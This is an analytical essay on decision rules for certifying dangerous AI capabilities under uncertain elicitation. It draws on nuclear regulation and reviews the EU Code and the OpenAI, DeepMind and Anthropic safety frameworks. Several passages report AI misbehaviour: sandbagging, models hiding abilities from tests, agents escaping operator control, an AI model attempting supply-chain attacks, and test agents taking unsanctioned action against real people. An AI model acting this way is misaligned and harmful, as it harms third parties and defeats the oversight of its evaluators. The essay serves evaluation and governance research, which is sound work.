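All of these rules start from a list of possible states. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) points out that decision theory covers only the possibilities on that list. A certifier who worries about unknown elicitation methods therefore has to add "some other method" as a state. Theorists agree that nobody should choose an action that is never better than an alternative and sometimes worse. That principle doesn't settle the running example, because release without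 safeguards is better if the attacker uses A, B or C, and safeguards are better if the attacker uses D.

### Minimax regret

In 1951 Leonard Savage suggested judging an action by its regret, meaning how much worse it turns out than the best action for the state that proves true. In terms of losses,

regret(a, m) = loss(a, m) − the smallest loss any available action has under m.

The certifier then chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this largest regret as the action's maximum distance from optimality. With safeguards costing 15 units, the regrets are:

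| Action | Attacker uses A, B or C | Attacker uses D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Safeguards | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Minimax regret chooses safeguards, as Wald's rule does, but the two rules differ when safeguards cost more. At a cost of 60, Wald's rule still requires them, because 60 is less than the worst-case loss of 100 from release. Minimax regret also treats overcaution as an error. Unnecessary safeguards would carry a regret of 60, against 40 for release, so it favours release.

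Manski shows that a planner who can divide a population between two treatments should often do so under minimax regret, but should still give everyone the same treatment under the worst-case criterion. Suppose a developer could apply the safeguards to a share f of its users, and that both costs and harm were proportional to the shares. The largest regret would be the greater of 15f and 85(1 − f), which is lowest, at 12.75, when f is 85%. Dividing the population makes sense for patients, because a doctor can assign them to treatments, but attackers would look for an account in the unprotected 15%.

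Manski and two colleagues have also applied minimax regret to climate policy. Climate scientists usually average the projections of several models, although nobody has been able to identify the best one. Manski's group instead treated each credible model as possibly true and looked for a policy with small regret under all of them. Averaging rival assumptions about attackers would describe an attacker nobody expects, so a certifier could likewise look for a decision with small regret under each assumption.

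A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the rule rejects can change its choice between two others. Suppose safeguards cost 45, so the rule chooses them, with a regret of 45 against 55 for release without safeguards. The developer then adds a third option, publishing the weights, which would bring a net benefit of 20 if the attacker used A, B or C and a loss of 300 if the attacker used D. Its regret is 255, so the rule rejects it. But the best outcome under A, B or C is now a gain of 20, which raises the regret of safeguards to 65, and the rule switches to release without safeguards. A developer could exploit this by adding options to the list.

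### Hurwicz's rule

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a different compromise in February 1951, for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. The decision-maker picks a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each action by

α × (largest loss) + (1 − α) × (smallest loss).

Let α be the weight on the worst outcome. Release without safeguards scores 100α, and using safeguards scores 15 for any α. Lower scores are better, so safeguards are the better choice when α exceeds 0.15. Setting α to 1 gives Wald's rule. The weight describes the certifier's caution, so no test result can show that it is wrong.

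Hurwicz's rule uses only the best and worst outcomes. If methods B and C also reached the threshold, the chance of a harmful attack in the running example would rise from 10% to 60%, but the score for release would still be 100α.

*Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains why this defect is hard to remove. Suppose one model is dangerous only under method A and another only under B and C. Each model behaves the same under B as under C, so it seems harmless to count those two as a single method. Each model is then dangerous under one method out of two, and a certifier with no probabilities has no reason to prefer either, so danger under two methods is no worse than danger under one. Hurwicz proved that any rule that is unaffected by relabelling and merging methods in this way, and meets two other mild conditions, must depend only on the best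 and worst outcomes.

The indifference to merging is attractive because an evaluator cannot change the result by counting rewordings of one prompt as separate methods. But it also means that the result cannot depend on how many distinct methods work. A reader of the post naturally concluded that someone who refuses to use probabilities has no principled way to weigh the middle cases.

### Known and unknown probabilities

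A certifier usually knows something about the probabilities without knowing them exactly. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates this situation with two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people would rather bet on the first urn than the second, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain both preferences, because if red had less than an even chance, black would have more.

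Ellsberg called the quality that people were avoiding "ambiguity". It depends on the amount, reliability and consistency of the available information. His examples include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, and an untried elicitation method fits both. Repeated runs with a fixed scaffold are more like the first urn, because the evaluator can measure how often they succeed.

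In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an axiomatic basis for the best-known rule for such cases, maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker keeps a set of plausible probability distributions, calculates each action's expected result under each one, and picks the action whose worst expected result is best. If the chance that the attacker uses D lies between 0.05 and 0.25, the worst expected loss from release is 25, so safeguards, with a loss of 15, are the better choice. If it lies between 0.05 and 0.12, the worst expected loss is 12, and release is better. The rule reduces to Wald's rule when the range is 0 to 1 and to the expected-value criterion when it is a single value.

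Only the upper end of the range matters here, so the result depends on how the certifier sets it. Suppose one panel of experts puts the chance of D between 5% and 12% and another puts it between 8% and 25%. Manski describes how to combine bounds by intersecting them. If both panels are right about the same quantity, it must lie between 8% and 12%, and the certifier should release. A certifier who thinks either panel might be wrong would use the whole range from 5% to 25% and add safeguards. The two expert panels that Lorenz and Fritz compared disagreed by more than this.

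Ellsberg's own rule is milder because it keeps the best estimate. In terms of losses, each action scores

ρ × (expected loss on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst reasonable expected loss),

where ρ measures confidence in the estimate. With a best estimate of 10% and a range of 5% to 25%, release scores 10ρ + 25(1 − ρ). It loses to safeguards costing 15 if ρ is below two thirds. More evidence raises ρ, and the rule gradually turns into the expected-value criterion.

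### Objections to ambiguity aversion

Savage's followers object that these rules break the sure-thing principle, his version of the independence condition. Many people's choices in Ellsberg's second example break this principle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown ratio. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on yellow. If black also wins in both bets, they prefer "yellow or black" to "red or black". Under the principle, this change should not affect their choice because it adds the same prize to both bets. But it turns the bet on yellow, whose chance of winning was unknown, into a bet with a known chance of 60 in 90.

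Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people kept to such choices after he explained the conflict. Savage himself was among them when Ellsberg last tested him. This is evidence that the choices aren't slips, although people can persist in a mistake.

Another objection is that ambiguity aversion counts the worst possibilities twice. A best estimate of 10% already takes into account the arguments for 25%, so giving extra weight to 25% distorts the certifier's own judgement. Ellsberg replies that someone may accept the estimate and still know how little evidence supports it. An action whose expected result stays much the same across the range protects against a bad estimate, often with only a small loss in expected value. This protection matters most to a certifier when the same estimate governs many releases, because an error would affect all of them.

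Ellsberg also conceded that his rule favours familiar actions, whose risks people think they know, even when those risks are high. This can work against safety if, for example, a developer keeps an old model in service because its rate of misuse is well documented, when a new model with untested but probably better protections would do less harm. The rule's results also depend on how wide a range each certifier considers "reasonable", and a developer can dispute that width as easily as a single probability.

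### Quantile rules

A regulator could avoid several of these arguments by fixing a percentile. In the online discussion of the "evals gap", a post by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, one contributor said it seemed impossible to strictly guarantee that no future elicitation technique will bring out a behaviour. The contributor thought that evaluators could instead predict a distribution of capabilities, for example for an actor willing to spend $1 million on improving a model in four years' time. If the 95% upper bound of that distribution crossed an agreed level, the developer would treat the model differently. Evaluators would also track the errors in their past predictions and allow for them.

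In the running example, there is a 10% chance that the attacker will reach a score of 50%. The 95% upper bound on the attacker's score is therefore 50%, which is above the threshold of 40%, and the certifier adds safeguards. With a 90% bound the figure would be 30%, and the certifier would not. The cost of safeguards plays no part in either result, which sets the quantile rule apart from the others:

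| Rule | Safeguards win if they cost less than |
|---|---|
| Expected loss, with a 10% chance of D | 10 |
| Ellsberg's rule, range 5% to 25%, ρ = 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Maxmin expected utility, range 5% to 25% | 25 |
| Minimax regret | 50 |
| Hurwicz's rule, α = 0.5 | 50 |
| Worst case | 100 |
| 95% quantile | any amount |

A 95% rule restricts a model whenever its chance of crossing the threshold is above 5%. This implies that safeguards cost a twentieth of the harm they prevent, just as a 1% limit on the probability of danger implies its own cost ratio.

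The rule also doesn't account for the severity of harm beyond the percentile. Suppose two models each have a 4% chance of crossing the threshold, and one would then cause 100 units of harm and the other 10,000. Both pass, although their expected harms are 4 and 400. Averaging the loss over the worst 5% of cases would distinguish them, giving 80 and 8,000. A quantile rule also doesn't limit the total risk from many releases. If ten such models pass and their risks are independent, there is a 34% chance that at least one is over the threshold.

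METR defended a 95% standard for its 2024 protocol by arguing that a model wrongly cleared by chance is probably only just above the threshold, and that being above it doesn't make a catastrophe certain. METR also thought that most of the uncertainty was about whether the threshold was in the right place. The argument is good for random variation between runs, which METR's interval measured, but weaker for elicitation gaps, because a new elicitation method can raise a score far past the threshold.

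### The 1988 change in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has moved from prescribed worst-case assumptions to a quantile. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its coolant, an emergency system has to cool the core before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. Rules from January 1974 required operators to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F. Appendix K to the rules prescribed conservative methods for the calculation. For example, operators had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power.

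Later research showed that real temperatures would be much lower than these methods predicted. The NRC's final rule, in the Federal Register (1988), therefore let operators use realistic calculations if they estimated the uncertainty and showed a "high level of probability" of staying within the limits. The NRC accepted 95% as high enough. Its advisory committee, the ACRS, noted that the limits themselves would stay, including the 2,200°F cap and a 17% cap on oxidation of the cladding.

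One commenter objected that the change was only about saving money and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. A plant that could raise its power by 5% stood to save between $18 million and $127 million in replacement energy. The NRC answered that the margins had served the public well in 1974, when uncertainty was great, but that keeping them after the uncertainty had shrunk would take resources from other safety work. Realistic calculations could also let operators reduce the radiation that weakens the reactor vessel.

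Under the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), operators had to compare their computer code's predictions with experiments that isolated a single process, such as the flow of water into one part of the vessel, and with experiments that simulated a whole accident in a scaled-down plant. They had to use both kinds of experiment at several scales and estimate the code's bias and uncertainty from the discrepancies. Where the experiments differed from a reactor, for example by using electrically heated rods instead of nuclear fuel, operators had to estimate the extra uncertainty separately. The NRC would not accept a code that gave overoptimistic predictions for larger plants.

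The research also showed that a formula in the supposedly cautious method, which Appendix K had listed as acceptable, overestimated how well the fuel would cool under some conditions. The NRC's 1988 rule let existing users keep the formula because the rest of their calculation was so conservative, but only as long as later changes didn't remove much of that conservatism. A set of worst-case assumptions in an AI evaluation can likewise include a lenient one that nobody has checked.

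The new method kept part of the worst-case approach. Operators still analysed a range of pipe breaks, but they could apply the 95% standard to only the worst break if they showed that its uncertainty covered the others. A certifier of AI models could do something similar by choosing the most capable attacker in a stated range, then estimating the 95th percentile of what that attacker could elicit.

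AI evaluators have some of the necessary evidence. Their experiments with token budgets resemble the tests of a single process, and positive controls show how well a method recovers a known ability. They lack an equivalent of the tests at several scales, which would show how far success on a proxy task carries over to a real attack. They also lack a long record of predictions about elicitation that later results confirmed or refuted. Even with such data, past tests would be a better guide to reactors than to models and attackers, because models can sandbag and attackers can search for the weakest point.

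Change was slow even with good data. The NRC allowed a partly realistic method in 1983 and kept Appendix K as an option in 1988. When it revised the appendix in 2000, it reported that most of these analyses still followed Appendix K. The choice of method also mattered less than it may for AI, because the NRC considered a large pipe break so unlikely that the choice would have little effect on public risk.

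### Deciding in stages

A certifier who can't yet justify a realistic estimate may be able to postpone the expensive part of the decision. In 2024, METR proposed doing this with an early-warning protocol that had a deliberately cautious threshold. It wanted developers to be able to run the protocol in under a month for less than $2 million. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would often pause and build more thorough evaluations before paying for protection against a danger that might not exist.

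The value of the second stage depends on the criterion. The table assumes that safeguards cost 15 and shows the most a certifier would pay for a test that reveals whether the attacker will use D. The imperfect test misses D one time in five and gives no false alarms, and the certifier adds safeguards only after an alarm.

| Rule | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
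| Expected loss, with a 10% chance of D | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Maxmin expected utility, range 5% to 25% | 11.25 | 7 |
| Minimax regret | 15 | 0 |

Under minimax regret, a perfect test is worth as much as the safeguards cost, because the only regret left is the price of the test. The imperfect test is worth nothing. It misses D one time in five, so if the attacker uses D, the expected regret is 17, which is more than the 15 from adding safeguards without testing. The test must detect D more than about 82% of the time to have any value under this rule.

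Using a cheap screen to choose which models get the better test can save money. Suppose the screen costs 0.5 units, flags every case in which the attacker will use D, and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. A perfect follow-up test costs 3. Screening every model, testing only the flagged ones and adding safeguards where the test shows they are needed gives an expected loss of 3.1, compared with 4.5 for testing every model and 6.1 for adding safeguards to every flagged model. The screen's threshold has to be cautious, because if the screen misses a fifth of the dangerous cases, the expected loss rises to 4.75, which is more than that of testing every model.

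The calculation assumes that the developer can delay release. Staging works for a developer that has not released its model, though less well if attackers may steal the weights during the pause. A developer that has already published the weights can no longer stage the release.

METR also warned that, under its own proposal, a developer whose model has crossed the first threshold may be under intense pressure to build a new evaluation that gives the desired result, and has ample opportunity to do so. If each replacement test has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, a developer that tries up to five independent tests and reports the first favourable one has a 67% chance of clearing it. METR called for independent experts and, where possible, the public to scrutinise new evaluations and thresholds.

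The nuclear case suggests more specific protections. The NRC changed the method of calculation but kept the temperature limit, so operators could not gain by arguing about both at once. It published the proposal for comment, and most of the supporting letters came from the industry that stood to benefit. It also required operators to report, within 30 days, any errors or changes that altered the calculated temperature by more than 50°F in total. Increases and decreases both counted towards that total, so one large error could not cancel out another. An AI regulator could similarly fix the capability threshold and the pass mark before the second stage begins, require developers to report every replacement test they run, and keep the restrictions in force until one of the agreed tests shows that they are unnecessary.

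## What evaluators, developers and rules require

US nuclear regulators kept the temperature limit fixed while they changed the calculation method. The main AI rules fix neither a limit nor a method. Developers largely set their own capability thresholds and defend their own tests. Whether a developer follows a worst-case or an expected-value criterion depends on which elicitation methods count, how its rule treats doubtful results, and what permits a release.

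### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how they can do so. Independent experts wrote the Code, and developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers elicitation.

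The glossary defines elicitation as work that enhances a model so that evaluators can accurately measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained". An average would not describe a full range, so the definition points towards the highest score. The word "likely" makes probability relevant to which methods count, but not to how their scores are weighted. In the running example, the evaluator has already scored 50% with method D, so that score is attainable, however unlikely the attacker is to use D. An untried method with a 20% chance of reaching 60% would probably fall outside the definition.

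Appendix 3.2 of the Code sets a minimum. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, for example by adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools, and by fine-tuning. The glossary places the state of the art beyond "best practice", so copying what other developers do is not enough. Signatories must also at least match two things:

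- the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in each risk scenario
- the expected use of the model, including the scaffolds and tools in products that the developer plans to build with it

The first requirement is close to Redwood Research's condition that the evaluator elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attacker does. The second requirement matters for harms that need no attacker, such as an agent escaping its operator's control.

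However, the developer writes the risk scenarios and so decides how capable the misuse actor is. The Code describes outsiders who might steal a model's weights as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million, but it has no such description of the people who might misuse the model. A developer whose scenario involved only a novice with a chat window could match that novice's elicitation with very little work, although the separate duty to use state-of-the-art techniques should prevent this.

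Under the Code, evaluators should also have access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

To decide whether to release a model, developers define risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities, including at least one level the model has not reached, and then apply a safety margin. Measure 4.1 requires the margin to account for later improvements in capability, safeguards that people may get around, and uncertainty in the assessment itself, such as "under-elicitation of model evaluations or historical accuracy of similar assessments". The reference to historical accuracy would support basing the margin on a record of past elicitation gaps.

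The size of the margin only has to be "appropriate", so two developers could reach opposite decisions from the same score. Each has to justify its choice in a report to the EU's AI Office, and the report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

Measure 3.4 also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm. Multiplying these would give an expected loss, but developers may express them as labels such as "moderate" and need not multiply them. The decision rule also does not weigh the harm against the benefits of release. A developer may proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and it must take further measures if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

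Under one exemption, a developer can skip independent evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must not score meaningfully higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. Newer models often gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so two models could score equally on these benchmarks but differ widely after full elicitation. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide" safety margin for this comparison, again without a figure.

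### Three developers' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to requiring maximal elicitation. OpenAI runs its evaluations to measure "the full extent" of a model's capabilities, using a version that rarely refuses, the best scaffolds available, and fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights. It aims for the high end of what it expects threat actors to achieve, which is less than the most anyone could achieve. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, as ailabwatch points out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

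The decision rule is less strict than the testing. OpenAI may deploy a model that reaches "High" once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. At "Critical", it must have such safeguards during development too, whatever its plans for release. The decision therefore depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, and people have to judge how likely those safeguards are to fail.

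OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies parts of this approach to legal requirements. It explains how the company's practices fit the EU Code and a Californian law, and it has risk tiers for the four risks that the Code specifies: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Google DeepMind allows more explicitly for improvement. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) continues a series of policies built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a severe risk. Under the 2025 versions, the company set an alert threshold in its tests to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. Evaluators gave the model scaffolding and other aids so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to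 build with it, which is a weaker standard than matching the best attacker.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework to include explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable, made after assessing the model overall. The April 2026 version also introduced Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered these changes an improvement but objected that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

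Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed rule. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with its standard safeguards (ASL-2) only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise the model needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm that these were enough. Evaluators had to test what a realistic attacker could elicit with their resources, and to forecast informally whether more training or elicitation would raise the results before the next full assessment.

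In February 2026, Anthropic introduced Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which shifted the emphasis to regular reports on overall risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps this structure and has a section on external review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the new design is based on flexibility and a "strong argument", and concludes that outsiders mainly have to trust Anthropic because it can change the policy's contents at any time. The new approach lets Anthropic consider evidence that no single threshold captures, but makes it harder to say in advance which result would stop a release.

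| Policy | Elicitation methods that count | Treatment of doubt | What permits release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | State of the art, at least matching misuse actors and expected use | A safety margin of no set size | The developer judges the risks acceptable |
| OpenAI | The high end of what threat actors are likely to achieve | One round of elicitation gives a lower bound | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk |
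| Google DeepMind | Aids that systems built on the model are likely to have | Alerts before the model reaches a critical level | The company judges the risk acceptable |
| Anthropic, 2025 | What a realistic attacker's resources could elicit | Stricter safeguards unless the model is far from the threshold | Distance from the threshold, or stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Whatever evidence the risk report presents | An overall argument, with some outside review | The company judges the overall risk |

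Under most of these policies, evaluators test something close to the worst case, and a committee then judges the likely risk. None of them prescribes averaging over elicitation methods or requires the developer to minimise expected loss.

The combination can be coherent if the high score triggers an investigation but doesn't decide the outcome. In the running example, the 50% score under method D would lead the committee to ask how likely an attacker is to use D, and the answer could justify declining expensive safeguards. But if the committee doesn't state the probability it used, outsiders can't tell whether it discounted the test result for a good reason or because the result was inconvenient.

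### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It applied them out of concern that the model might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this capability for every earlier model. It concluded that it could no longer do so for Opus 4, although it had not established that the model had the capability.

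For this decision, the policy required evidence that the model was well short of the threshold, so an ordinary negative result was not enough. The rule works like a quantile rule with an unstated percentile rather than a pure worst-case criterion, because "ruled out" has to mean that the probability is low enough. A company that considers a danger ruled out at 1% will add safeguards more often than one that uses 10%.

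An expected-value reasoner might well have made the same choice. Anthropic designed the safeguards to block a narrow set of weapons-related requests, so most users would lose little if the safeguards proved unnecessary. Even a small chance of such a large harm would justify that loss. Worst-case and expected-value reasoning would lead to different decisions if the only precaution were to withhold the model from everyone.

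OpenAI used similar wording about Astra, announcing after a series of test results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) called the evidence that Astra might be Critical preliminary. The company was already strengthening its monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards at every stage of training.

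Before OpenAI announced in September that Astra had reached the Critical level, the company had already acted on the possibility that it had. Because the Critical threshold triggers duties during development, waiting for proof would have left training without the safeguards the framework requires. OpenAI still released Astra after the rating, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

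Anthropic went further in November 2026 and acted on a forecast. Its policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes or expects the speed-up. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but Anthropic did not base its decision on that measured speed-up.

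Anthropic was forecasting whether the speed-up would pass a threshold. It did not publish a comparison of probability-weighted losses, so its use of the word "expect" does not refer to the expected-value criterion. Acting on a forecast gives a developer time to prepare. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the developer starts only when it observes the danger, the safeguard will be six months late. Starting early risks spending money on a danger that comes later than expected, or never. Better elicitation could in principle have settled the two "cannot rule out" decisions, because they concerned abilities that a finished or nearly finished model might already have had. It could not have settled the forecast, because no test of a current model can establish what a later one will do.

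### Favourable conditions in AISI's cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives some outside support to a developer's threshold decision. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 of the runs it completed. Only some of the test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* lists most of the conditions below.

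| Condition | Effect on the model's task | What the successes leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Easier | Whether users of the public version could get the same help |
| Automated protection, but no human or AI responders | Easier | Whether the model could escape detection |
| A router error exposed internal services | Easier | Whether the model could have broken in from outside |
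| A Windows feature that protects credentials was off | Easier | Whether the same attack works with the feature on |
| Internet off | Harder | What the model could do with online tools |
| No human steering | Harder | How much the model could help a skilled attacker |

The result is a lower bound on what the models can do in these conditions, but because of this mixture it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on real attacks.

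Testing under conditions that favor the attacker is more informative when the model fails. If GPT-5.6 Sol could not take over the network with its safeguards off and nobody watching, it probably would not have managed with the same tools against active defenders. Evaluators who want to clear a model therefore have good reason to make the attack easy. If the model succeeds, the certifier still has to judge whether it would also succeed under harder conditions.

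To estimate expected harm, a certifier would need several more probabilities. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting past the public model's safeguards, a 50% chance of gaining a first foothold in a company, and a 30% chance of avoiding its defenders. If the model then always takes over the network, each attempt has a 3% chance of success. The AISI result is evidence only about the final step, taking over the network. Repeated attempts are plausible because runs are cheap, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 78%. But if the safeguards either hold in every attempt or fail in every attempt, that chance can't exceed 20%.

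The result is still directly relevant to OpenAI's definition of Critical, which includes devising new attacks when given only a general goal. AISI gave the agents an objective but no instructions for reaching it, and the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI considered the findings to support a Critical rating for both models. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so the absence of defenders matters less to the rating than it would to an estimate of harm.

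Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre draws the same distinction in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, and notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI plans to test future models from both outside and inside the network, which would separate gaining access from the later stages of an attack.

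In July 2026 AISI gave agents open internet access during a cyber test because attackers would have it. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It tightened internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic has also temporarily stopped many tests with internet access.

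These precautions are sensible, because the most realistic test is now sometimes too dangerous to run, but they deny evaluators the internet access that attackers still have. A developer that tests without the internet may struggle to meet the EU Code's requirement to match misuse actors. It could build a realistic copy of the relevant online services, or allow for the missing access in its safety margin.

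### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 risk report, which covers the period up to July 15, Anthropic raised its assessment of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that judgement in October. According to a heading in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

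METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or the success of its alignment training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The two findings are compatible because they have to meet different standards. Suppose a reviewer's best estimate of the chance of a catastrophe is 0.5%, but the evidence can't exclude 5%, and society will accept at most 1%. A certifier who goes by best estimates would accept the risk, but one who requires evidence ruling out a risk above 1% would reject it. Anthropic's safeguards decision of May 2025 followed the stricter standard for weapons, while a conclusion that misalignment risk is "low" only has to meet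 the more lenient one.

METR's doubt about detection also limits how much weight the report deserves, because methods that would miss a higher risk provide little evidence that the risk is low. METR's agreement therefore depends mainly on its view of what the models could not yet do, which offers less protection if capabilities keep growing.

Misalignment risk also depends on propensity, because a model causes this kind of harm only if it is both inclined to act against its developer's wishes and able to do so without being stopped. The highest score on a capability test is evidence about ability. To assess inclination, a team would have to look for bad behaviour that may be rare and that a model might never show in a test it recognises. If a model is certainly too weak to cause a catastrophe, its propensities matter little for this risk. As that becomes less certain, the argument that the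 risk is low has to rely more on evidence about propensity, which METR found inadequate.

### What developers disclose

METR could reach its own view partly because it saw more than the public did. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also received an unredacted text for its earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It published its reviews of two successive versions, with an appendix on the differences between them.

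The EU Code divides disclosure in the same way. Developers that sign it have to give the AI Office a description of how they elicited the model, all relevant results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They have to publish only a summary, where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore be able to judge a method set that outside researchers never see.

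Company policies have also been uneven in how they cover elicitation. An early comparison, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found that seven companies' policies covered capability elicitation, while twelve described how the company would update its policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) later compared what eight developers had reported with the wording of Appendix 3.2. One entry, for example, records flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons-related tests. Because this comparison covers only what developers report, it cannot show whether a developer that reported nothing did thorough work or none.

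The more useful disclosures let a certifier apply a different criterion from the evaluator's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For a set of 22 narrower challenges, it instead reports how many the model solved at least once, which was 20. AISI published both kinds of summary for Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones". The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. A certifier worried about a single successful break-in can use the number of finished attacks, and one tracking progress between models can use the average number of steps.

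Developers sometimes admit that their elicitation fell short. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reported that one test of the model's ability to time harmful actions strategically was "under-elicited" enough to undermine confidence in the result, and that it had no replacement test. Mowshowitz recommended assuming that future models have the ability, because a model hiding it would also fail the test. This is a worst-case assumption about a single ability, and an outsider could argue for it only because Anthropic had published the test's weakness.
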